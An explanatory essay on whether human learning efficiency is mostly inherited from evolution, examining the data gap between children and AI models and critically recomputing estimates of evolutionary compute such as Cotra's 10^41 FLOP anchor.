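# Is human learning mostly inherited from evolution? The dispute over lifetime data, the genome and evolutionary compute

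## The question and four ways to measure a training signal

People become competent with far less data than artificial intelligence (AI) systems need. Language is the best-known example. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receive roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child does, according to *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023). A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also counts the teenager's previous 16 years of life as data. He still estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much for their self-driving cars. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best Go players in history, trained on several human lifetimes of simulated play, as the cognitive scientist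 Thomas Griffiths notes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). A learner that needs little data to reach a given level has high sample efficiency, and the dispute is about where human sample efficiency comes from.

One answer is the way people learn within a single life. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, presents a framework in which children learn language faster than AI because of how they learn from information, not because of how much they receive. The other answer is that evolution did much of the training before birth, so a comparison that starts at birth leaves out most of the human training. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues attributed to some advocates of neural networks the view that evolution amounts to an immense "pretraining" phase. They agreed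 that people approach most new tasks, such as a new video game, from a much richer starting point than a network does. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training a network from scratch may have more in common with evolution than with an adult learning a new concept.

Both answers can be partly true, and they are hard to separate because genes also build the brain's learning process. Anyone who says humans learn quickly because they have a better way of learning still has to explain where it came from. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people inherit knowledge of the world or a good method for acquiring it.

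### Training, priors and selection

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. For each example, the network produces an output, a formula computes an error score called the loss, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model's first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which it predicts a vast body of text one token at a time. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Later stages are much smaller, because a pretrained model can learn a new task from far fewer examples than a network with random parameters would need.

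All this takes arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s is a rate per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A cluster that sustained 10^19 FLOP/s would reach that total in 10^7 seconds, a little under four months.

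A learner's conclusions never depend on data alone. Griffiths uses the standard term inductive bias for everything else that shapes them. A newborn gazelle, which runs soon after birth, relies heavily on inductive bias, while a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error relies on data. Bayesian statistics represents inductive bias as the prior, the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. Suppose a learner gives the right hypothesis odds of 1 to 1,000, and each observation is twice as probable under that hypothesis as under its rivals. Each observation then doubles the odds, so the learner needs ten observations to reach roughly even odds. A learner that started at even odds would not need those ten observations.

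A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Ten bits are enough to pick one out of 1,024 equally likely options.

Natural selection improves learners by another route. Copying introduces random changes into genomes, and variants that lead to more offspring become more common. A training signal is whatever changes a learner so that it performs better. For a network it is data or reward, and for a lineage it is differences in survival and reproduction. An animal may take in years of sights and sounds, but this experience affects later genomes only through the number of offspring the animal leaves.

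Meta-learning, which trains a system to become good at learning new tasks, is a close parallel in machine learning. An inner loop learns one task, and an outer loop adjusts the learner's starting point or settings so that the inner loop goes better. Griffiths maps the inner loop to individual learning and the outer loop to evolution, and illustrates both with the MAML algorithm. Let θ be the network's initial parameters. For each task t, the inner loop takes one step of gradient descent to get φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ), where Lₜ is the loss on that task and α is the step size. The outer loop then searches for the θ that minimizes the sum of the losses Lₜ(φₜ). It scores a starting point by how well the learner does after learning, so the best θ may perform badly on every task before that step.

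Computer scientists had combined the two loops decades before MAML. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a simulation in which an organism has 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) ways of wiring them brings any benefit. Each of 20 genes makes its connection present, makes it absent, or leaves it to learning, which here means trying random settings. Each correct inherited bit halves the learner's search, so an organism with ten connections correctly fixed has only 1,024 combinations to search instead of over a million. Evolution found the good wiring only when organisms could learn. It then took far fewer than a million organisms, although none passed on the settings it had learned. Selection had little effect on the last few open connections, because a few trials were nearly always enough to learn them. Hinton and Nowlan called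 the example extreme and unrealistic, but it shows why asking whether inheritance or learning was responsible may have no clear answer, since in their model neither alone would have found the good wiring in reasonable time.

### What "mostly evolutionary" could mean

The claim that human learning is mostly evolutionary has at least four readings.

The question could be about what share of the computation happened during evolution. This compares evolutionary compute, the FLOP that nervous systems performed over the whole evolution that led to humans, with lifetime compute, the FLOP that one brain performs from birth to maturity. Evolutionary compute is almost automatically larger, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years and enormous populations.

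The question could be about the share of data observed, which compares everything our ancestors' senses took in with what one child takes in. Evolution's share is larger here too, but nearly all of those observations were lost when the animals that made them died.

On a third reading, the question is how much of the information stored in the adult brain, in bits, comes from the genome and how much from experience. The size of the genome caps the inherited part. Patel relies on this reading when he argues that the genome is too small to hold anything like the parameters of a pretrained model. He thinks evolution more probably supplied the equivalent of hyperparameters (settings that a designer fixes before training, such as the step size α above) and loss functions, while the equivalent of parameter training still happens during a person's lifetime.

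The last way is to measure how much the inheritance speeds up individual learning, meaning how much more data a person would need without it. This is a ratio rather than a share, and it can't be calculated by counting FLOP or bits. Measuring it requires comparing learners that have the inheritance with learners that lack it.

### A toy example

A designer has a learning program with 1,000 possible settings. Trying one setting means training the program once on a million examples, which takes 10^12 FLOP. The designer tries all 1,000, keeps the best setting, discards what the trial runs learned, and trains the program from scratch. This final run stores a million bits in the program's parameters. With an ordinary setting, the program would have needed two million examples to do as well.

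| Measure | The search | The final run | Contribution of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10^15 FLOP | 10^12 FLOP | 99.9% |
| Data processed | 10^9 examples | 10^6 examples | 99.9% |
| Information stored | at most about 10 bits | 10^6 bits | about 0.001% |
| Speed of learning | – | 10^6 examples instead of 2 × 10^6 | halves the data needed |

So, depending on the measure, the final program is almost entirely a product of the search, hardly a product of it at all, or twice as efficient because of it. These statements don't conflict. Even the row for data depends on whether repeated examples count. If all the trials reused the same million examples, the search processed a billion examples but added no new ones.

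The figure of 10 bits is log₂(1,000), or 9.97, rounded. Someone who already has the list of 1,000 settings needs only that many bits to learn which one won. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) applies the same rule to real networks, counting log₂(H) bits for a setting chosen from H values known in advance. The rule leaves out the program and the list of settings, which the designer wrote beforehand. Evolution had no designer, and selection had to produce the program as well, so the real inheritance is much larger than 10 bits. The example shows only that the resources used to find a setting, the information it contains and the effect it has need not be proportional.

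They also differ in practice. Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and researchers kept and copied the designs that scored best on it. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) estimates how long a description an expert would need to rebuild two of the leading designs, if that expert knew everything in the field up to the creation of the test images and nothing since. The estimates range from 362 to 1,032 bits, depending on the design and the method of counting. The expert's network would start from different random numbers and end with very different parameters, but perform about as well. The worldwide search for better designs therefore produced a result that fits in a short paragraph, and each new network still had to learn its content from the photographs.

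A short description can also save a lot of data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, repeating the text or enlarging the model eventually made performance on new text worse. The fixes included raising weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, to about 30 times its usual value and averaging the outputs of several separately trained models. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. This estimate assumes unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models, so part of the saving comes from extra computation.

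The value of a single bit varies with the circumstances. An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, and choosing the newer Muon over the standard AdamW is a choice between two options, or one bit. *Muon* (2025) found that this choice roughly halved the FLOP needed to reach a given loss, whereas *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it reduced the tokens needed by 10–15%.

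*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) reports the closest experimental counterpart to evolution itself. It treated a small network's starting parameters as its genome. In each generation, the networks trained on a task, and those that performed best after training became parents. Their offspring inherited randomly altered copies of the parents' parameters from before training. One task was to learn which attributes belong to which items, such as kinds of animals and plants. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks were no better at this task before training than networks that had not evolved, but they needed only 148 passes through the data to master it, against 1,597 for the others. The comparison with people is limited because the genome held every starting parameter, which no animal's genome could do for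 its brain, and because the networks learned the same task on which selection had acted. *Model Connectomes* (Kotar and Tuckute, 2025) passed on something closer to a wiring diagram, then trained a language model on 100 million tokens, which is closer to the amount of language a child encounters. The model matched or beat two similar models that lacked the inheritance.

Forecasters care about this question because it bears on how much computation a human-level AI might need. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines put evolutionary compute at about 10^41 FLOP and lifetime compute at about 10^24, a difference of 17 orders of magnitude. If engineers have to repeat evolution's search, the first number is the relevant one. If they already have a good enough learning program, or can find one with little computation, the second is a better guide. Evolution's large share of past computation does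 not settle which number applies. In the toy example, a second designer who learns the winning setting from the first needs only 10^12 FLOP, but a designer with no such tip, and no theory that narrows down the 1,000 settings, has to repeat the search.

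## Counting neurons over evolutionary history

The estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolutionary compute multiplies three rounded numbers: the time since the first nervous systems, the number of animals alive at any moment, and the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate one animal. Nobody can observe any of these for most of the past. An estimate made eight years earlier with the same kind of multiplication spanned thirteen orders of magnitude.

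### Replaying a billion years in one

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked whether engineers might soon evolve an intelligent program by rerunning natural selection on a fast computer. Most of the computation in such a search typically goes into scoring the variants. They argued that scoring a variant for intelligence would plausibly require simulating a brain as it develops, learns and thinks. They therefore counted neurons, the signalling cells of a nervous system, rather than organisms.

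Shulman and Bostrom begin their count with insects, which dominate animal biomass on land. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assumed that every insect has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10^24. They then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, from copepods (tiny crustaceans) to mammals, which gave 10^25.

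The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is, and they give figures for four levels of detail. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer has to run 10^9 times faster than nature. It therefore needs 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the computing power per neuron, which works out as follows.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
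| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches the table, but the lower end is a thousand times smaller than the 10^34 that their own inputs produce. This difference affects their conclusion that a century of growth in ordinary computers would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they put growth at one order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would take a machine like the K computer almost exactly to 10^31. Their conclusion is therefore safe if the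 lower end is 10^34, but very close to failing if it is 10^31.

These figures are the speeds needed to finish the computation in a year. A computer that took ten years would need only a tenth of the speed. Multiplying by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total of 3 × 10^41 FLOP for the neuron model that needs the least compute and 3 × 10^51 FLOP for the one that needs the most. The published lower end would correspond to 3 × 10^38 FLOP.

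### A world of nematodes

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to predict when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used several biological quantities, called biological anchors, as reference points for the compute needed to train a powerful AI. One of these, the evolution anchor, is evolutionary compute.

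Almost all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other organisms with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. For the animals, she assumes 10^21 nematodes, worms that are mostly under a millimetre long. Each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, a figure she bases on the roughly 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons) in the well-studied species *C. elegans*. The population then performs 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP every second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

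Cotra used worms to represent the evolution of human intelligence because she concluded that the average ancestor was tiny. Today's seven billion or so people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, nearly as much as the nematodes. But there were far fewer people during most of human evolution, and none for most of the 600 million years, whereas she thinks the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same.

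*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so her inputs imply about 3 × 10^23 neurons alive at a time, at about 33 FLOP/s each, which allows a direct comparison of the two calculations.

| | Neurons alive | FLOP/s per neuron | Seconds | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, recalculated | 10^25 | 1 to 10^10 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Cotra | 3 × 10^23 | 33 | 10^16 | 10^41 |

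The low-end results differ by only a factor of three, because they assume different lengths of time. They agree this closely partly by luck. The 2012 calculation has about 33 times as many neurons, but the 2020 calculation assumes 33 times as much compute for each, so the differences cancel. The range above the low end comes entirely from the compute assumed per neuron, which accounts for ten orders of magnitude.

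Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, misstates the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

### How many small animals there were

Cotra took her population figure of 10^21 nematodes from Reducing Suffering's *how many wild animals are there*, a set of self-described amateur estimates. It is the logarithmic midpoint of that source's range, 10^20 to 10^22. A more careful source, van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther's *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, supports her figure with a mapped estimate of 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes in surface soils, which excludes deeper soil and the ocean floor. For the present day, 10^21 is therefore unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

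The 2012 insect count is less reliable. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018) traced the figure of 10^19 insects to its sources and found that most of the animals in it are springtails and mites. Nobody had counted a springtail's neurons, but scaling down from a fruit fly by body size gives about 5,800 per springtail. If 1–5% of the animals are the size of fruit flies and the rest resemble springtails, the total is about 10^23 neurons, a tenth of what Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

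Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that all animals together have 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, with nematodes, small land arthropods and fish contributing roughly equal amounts. By this count, the 2012 total of 10^25 is 10 to 100 times too high, while the 3 × 10^23 implied by the nematode calculation is within the range. The count is rough, and some totals differ between its summary and its main text. The upper figure for nematodes, for example, is 7.7 × 10^23 neurons in one and 2.73 × 10^24 in the other. The count is also not fully independent of the 2020 report, because Paul Christiano, who commissioned the count, was one of Cotra's technical advisers.

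Past populations are much harder to estimate. Eukaryote Writes Blog measures the history of nervous systems in neuron-years, where one neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. Its lower estimate multiplies a present-day count of 2.29 × 10^23 neurons by the 470 million years since insects appeared, which gives about 10^32. Its upper estimate, about 7 × 10^32, starts 540 million years ago and scales the number of neurons with the estimated biomass of plants and animals. Cotra's inputs come to about 10^32 neuron-years, and Shulman and Bostrom's to 10^34. All these calculations project modern populations backwards, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many worms lived 400 million years ago. Still, the total would change by several orders of magnitude only if the oceans and soils had been almost empty of small animals for most of the period, or far more crowded than they are now.

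### From synapses to FLOP

The 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm is what a computer would need to imitate its nervous system, assuming each synapse requires slightly more than one operation per second. Cotra's figure for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, implies a similar rate of 1 to 10 operations per second per synapse. The reasoning is that a typical synapse passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second, so a few operations per signal might be enough.

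The FLOP assigned to a nematode's neurons might be far too few if much of what matters happens inside the cell, or too many if a simpler program could do the same job as thousands of neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites estimates for the human brain, collected by Joe Carlsmith, that run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the worm's figure is wrong by the same factor as the brain's, the evolutionary total could be anywhere from 10^38 to 7 × 10^47 FLOP, a much wider range than any plausible error in the number of nematodes would produce.

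The conversion from neurons to FLOP/s also affects which animals contribute most. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s with a little under 10^11 neurons, each neuron performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, around 300 times as much as a worm's, because it has so many more synapses. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that fish have between 4 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23 neurons. If a fish neuron performed as much computation as a human one, the world's fish would perform at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP/s, 40 times as much as the nematodes. The true figure per fish neuron is probably lower, but even at 250 FLOP/s the fish would equal or exceed the worms. Astral Codex Ten endorses the idea that all animals other than nematodes are a rounding error, which is fair for humans, who were few until recently, but doubtful for fish.

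Cotra mentions two reasons why her neuron-based total could be too low. It leaves out the evolution of the cells that preceded true neurons, and for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. One critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss objects more broadly that counting only neurons treats their activity as the only relevant computation, even though evolution changed DNA. Taken far enough, this objection means also simulating bodies and their surroundings, which would take separate computation that neither calculation includes.

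### When to start the clock

The start date makes relatively little difference, because the longest period in use is only about twice the shortest. Shulman and Bostrom used a billion years, which they acknowledged is longer than nervous systems have existed. Other estimates start between 600 million and 470 million years ago.

Starting the count much earlier would include bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, of which 4–6 × 10^30 are alive today. Shulman and Bostrom leave them out because an engineer can run computers on electricity and doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. They note one dissenter, the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems, such as the organization of the genome in a way that made later variants more likely to be useful.

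According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the researcher Ege Erdil has argued that all the capacities relevant to general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years. Counting from then shortens the time to 3 × 10^14 seconds and lowers the total to 3 × 10^39 FLOP. But a simulation starting then would already need a working ape brain, and the 10^41 FLOP estimate was supposed to include the compute needed to evolve one.

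### Whose neurons count

Cotra's anchor includes neural computation on every branch of the animal family tree, as the research group Epoch AI pointed out in a 2022 summary of her report. She writes about the computation our ancestors performed, but the 10^21 figure is an estimate of the world's nematode population, and most animals that ever lived have no living human descendants.

A good argument for a narrower count is that a useful mutation in a beetle could not reach the human line, so selection among beetles added nothing directly to the human genome. But someone trying to rerun evolution would not know in advance which branch would lead to intelligence, and would have to run the failed branches too. Other species also shaped the human line as predators, food and competitors. If every failed branch is included, however, there is no obvious place to stop. The same reasoning would include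 planets where intelligence never evolved, which is how selection effects enter the dispute.

Neither calculation gives a separate estimate for the population of human ancestors, so any figure is a guess. If the human line had consisted of 10^12 worm-like animals for the whole period, the total would be 10^16 × 10^12 × 10^4 = 10^32 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude lower. Later ancestors had bigger brains, though. Shulman and Bostrom say that fewer than 10^7 people were alive at a time before agriculture. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they would have performed up to 3 × 10^35 FLOP in a million years, thousands of times the worms' total over 300 million years. If only ancestors are counted, then, recent ones with large brains could easily account for most of the computation, unlike in a count that includes every nematode.

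Counting only vertebrates is a middle option, since they include the human line for most of the period along with many side branches. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that vertebrates have accumulated 1.5 to 5.25 × 10^31 neuron-years, almost all of them in fish. The table converts this estimate into FLOP in two ways and shows how other changes, made one at a time, affect the total of 10^41.

| Change to the 2020 calculation | New total in FLOP |
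|---|---|
| 10^20 nematodes, or 10^22 | 10^40, or 10^42 |
| Clock starts a billion years ago | 3 × 10^41 |
| Clock starts 10 million years ago | 3 × 10^39 |
| Each worm neuron costs 1,000 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^42 |
| Each worm neuron needs a Hodgkin–Huxley model | 4 × 10^45 |
| Only vertebrates count, at the cost of a worm neuron | 2 × 10^40 to 5 × 10^40 |
| Only vertebrates count, at the cost of a human neuron | 5 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 |
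| Only 10^12 worm-like ancestors count | 10^32 |

An estimate that counts only vertebrates can exceed the original estimate for all animals if it assumes more compute per neuron, because the original assumes so little. The population of small animals is one of the firmer inputs to the calculation, though it sounds like the least certain. The serious disagreements are about what a neuron does and which animals to count, and more fieldwork on nematodes would not settle either.

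### What a designer could leave out

Ahuja and Schmidt observe that critics of the anchor rarely distinguish what evolution did from what engineers would need, even though the two require different calculations.

Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence, and a cleverer animal may need more energy or a longer childhood. Where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to make up for these disadvantages. Shulman and Bostrom add that much selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, as when parasites and immune systems keep adapting to each other. An engineer could instead score programs on intelligence alone, using tests that gradually get harder. These tests might also help the search get past local optima, designs that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have reliably proved lethal,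 and it doesn't use the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects.

Cotra gives two further reasons. Population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can support, and nothing adjusts them to keep computation low, so they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Selection also works with a very noisy signal, because an animal with excellent genes may still drown or starve. As a rough example, suppose a gene variant raises the average number of offspring by 1%, while luck makes the number vary between animals by about as much as the average itself. Detecting the advantage would take tens of thousands of animals, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number observed. With a tenth of the noise, a test would need a hundredth as many animals.

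Some of these savings have drawbacks. A smaller population produces fewer new mutations, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, so a designer who cut it drastically might have to wait longer for a useful one. Tests that use less computation may also miss something. Shulman and Bostrom think a good test could use far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole natural life, but they concede that a sceptic might insist on surroundings close to those in which our ancestors evolved. They find the extreme form of that position implausible and argue that an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

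Shulman and Bostrom expected all this to save many orders of magnitude, but they found no good basis for a number and said it could be 5, 10 or 25. Those savings would reduce 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The last figure is what the K computer could perform in one second, and is far less than the 10^24 FLOP of a single human lifetime, so a saving that large would be possible only if the search never had to simulate anything like a human childhood. Applied to the top of their own range, 3 × 10^51, a saving of 25 orders of magnitude would leave 3 × 10^26, close to the largest training runs of 2025. Reducing 10^41 to one lifetime requires a saving of 17 orders of magnitude, well within the range they could not rule out.

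Existing AI systems give some reason to expect that engineers will need much less computation than evolution used. Cotra compares evolution with AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game *StarCraft II* with about 10^23 FLOP of training. At 10^25 FLOP/s, the animals in her calculation performed that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers' methods were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. A training run of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to ten seconds of evolution, and language models trained at that scale can hold a conversation and write software. The comparison is not entirely fair to evolution, because these systems had human designers and the language models also learned from text written by people. But it does show that engineers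 can produce many useful abilities with far less computation than preceded them in nature.

Cotra accepted most of this and still centred her estimate of the compute a designer would need on 10^41 FLOP, with a spread of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards smaller amounts. She wrote that lowering the centre would have been reasonable, but she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on the others, and she left the figure alone partly to make up for anything the count had missed, such as the precursors of neurons. As an estimate of how much computation animal brains did, 10^41 follows directly from the three inputs. Using it to estimate what engineers would need also relies on a rough guess that the undercounting and the possible savings cancel out.

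## Checks on the evolutionary estimate: energy, environments and luck

We can use sunlight to set an upper limit on evolutionary compute, because computation takes energy and almost all life gets its energy from the Sun. This method doesn't require estimating how many nematodes lived 400 million years ago, which is much less certain than how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. The hard part is estimating how many FLOP a joule of energy can produce.

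### From sunlight to FLOP

Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and erasing it means resetting it to 0 whichever it held. The cell then has less entropy, a measure of how many states something could be in. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must absorb enough heat to gain at least as much entropy as the cell lost. The minimum heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Only a reversible computer, which never erases information, could avoid this minimum.

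In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil applied the principle to the whole planet and arrived at a bound of about 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the ideal maximum is about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four rough deductions.

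| Reason for the deduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real systems work far from the ideal limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution | 2 to 3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |

Together these remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude and leave 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

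Most of this reduction is a matter of judgement, since physics alone sets only a very loose limit. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) estimates that one FLOP takes about 10^-19 joules in the ideal case and about 10^-11 joules on current chips. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, enough for 4 × 10^52 ideal FLOP, or 400 billion times Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for the world's nervous systems.

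Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the ideal limit with the efficiency of a human. They assumed that the average joule reaching the Earth produced less computation than a joule used by a person. This seems safe if only nervous systems count, since most sunlight warms the air, land and sea. One version of their calculation divides the brain's power consumption by its FLOP/s. The other uses all the energy in a person's food, including the energy that runs the rest of the body. The table applies both methods to all the sunlight of a billion years, assuming 20 watts for the brain, 100 watts for the body and Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s.

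| Efficiency | Joules per FLOP | Total FLOP from all sunlight | Cap given by Ahuja and Schmidt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 2 × 10^-14 | 2 × 10^47 | 6 × 10^40 |
| Human body | 10^-13 | 4 × 10^46 | 2 × 10^40 |

Their caps are roughly three million times lower than these totals, so the caps must also include either a large deduction for energy that never powered a nervous system or a much lower figure for the brain's FLOP/s. Their best guesses for what evolution used are lower still, at 9 × 10^37 FLOP with the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^37 with the body's.

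Cotra's 10^41 is higher than both caps, but only by a factor of two to six, and the inputs are too uncertain for that to rule it out. A simpler check uses photosynthesis, which captures the energy that animals eventually eat. *Life's Energy and Information* cites Gorshkov's estimate that all life could process 10^35 bits per second if it used everything photosynthesis captures at an ideal 10^-21 joules per bit. This implies that photosynthesis captures about 10^14 watts. Cotra's nematodes, at 10^25 FLOP/s, would need 0.2% of that power if they were as efficient as a human brain, and 1% if they were as efficient as a whole human body. Photosynthesis could therefore supply the energy her figure requires. If all the energy it has captured since the first nervous systems had gone into brains as efficient as a human's, the total would be about 5 × 10^43 FLOP.

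A cap of this kind limits how much computation animals can have performed, but not how much a computer would need to imitate them, because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Simulating every worm neuron with a Hodgkin–Huxley model would take 4 × 10^45 FLOP, which is well above the photosynthesis cap but breaks no physical law. The caps also depend on the same uncertain conversion as the neuron count. If the brain performs a thousand times as many FLOP/s as Cotra assumed, animals get a thousand times as many FLOP from each joule, and the caps rise by the same factor.

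### Computation outside neurons

Every cell processes information, not just nerve cells, because it reads its DNA to make proteins and copies it before dividing. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, treated all life as one parallel computer, with DNA as its memory and the reading of DNA as its processing. They estimated that the world contains 5.3 × 10^37 bases, the letters of DNA, with an uncertainty of about two thirds either way. The enzyme that reads DNA moves at roughly 30 bases per second. Multiplying the two gives about 10^39 operations per second.

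That figure is an extreme upper limit. It assumes a reading enzyme on every base, though a real enzyme covers dozens of bases and much of the DNA in nature is idle at any moment. Landenmark and colleagues could not estimate how much is idle, and they conservatively claim only that the rate exceeds 10^24 per second. Energy limits narrow this range of fifteen orders of magnitude. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) calculates that 10^39 operations per second, at 10^-19 joules each, would need 10^20 watts, about a thousand times the sunlight absorbed at the Earth's surface. It concludes that the true rate is below 10^30 to 10^32. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) estimates the rate at 2.5 × 10^29.

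If one operation on a base counts as one FLOP, this last rate is 25,000 times that of Cotra's nematodes, and over the 600 million years since the first nervous systems it adds up to about 10^45 FLOP. Bacteria and plants perform most of these operations. Animals hold 0.8% of the world's DNA, and if they also performed 0.8% of the operations, their rate would still be 200 times that of Cotra's nematodes.

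Whether to include this depends on the purpose. Leaving it out is arbitrary if the aim is to estimate how much information processing preceded human intelligence. One reader of Sempere's essay on the evolution anchor, discussed below, made this point about immune systems and about simple organisms, which solve fairly hard problems without neurons. An engineer has much less reason to include it, because most reading of DNA just keeps cells alive, and a computer can generate random mutations with very little computation.

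Once an estimate counts more than neurons, there is no obvious place to stop. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a critic, writing as Meandering Moose, who wanted to simulate evolution atom by atom. The critic assumed 1 FLOP/s per atom, 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, then multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary and 1 FLOP/s per atom almost certainly too low. Estimates for a single brain also depend on what is counted. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) puts the brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second if an operation is the firing of a neuron or synapse, and higher if it is the release or binding of a neurotransmitter, one of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

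### Paying for the world

Even if neurons are all that matters, simulated neurons need an environment to respond to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra had counted the computation needed to run every brain but not the computation needed to run the world around it. Training AlphaGo, for example, requires simulating the Go board as well as running the network. A Go board takes very little computation, but an ocean full of predators might take a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that evolution had a physically realistic world without needing to simulate one. They also considered giving the simulated brains robot bodies in the real world, but robots can't be sped up the way a simulation can, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

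Sempere did not know how much compute simulating the environment would add, and his two reference points are far apart. The game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a detailed model of the Earth's atmosphere occupies a supercomputer. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for each throughout evolution would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the game and 4 × 10^29 for an atmospheric model, at most a few trillionths of 10^41. These figures support ignoring the environment's compute only if one copy of the game, or a model of the air with no animals in it, is enough.

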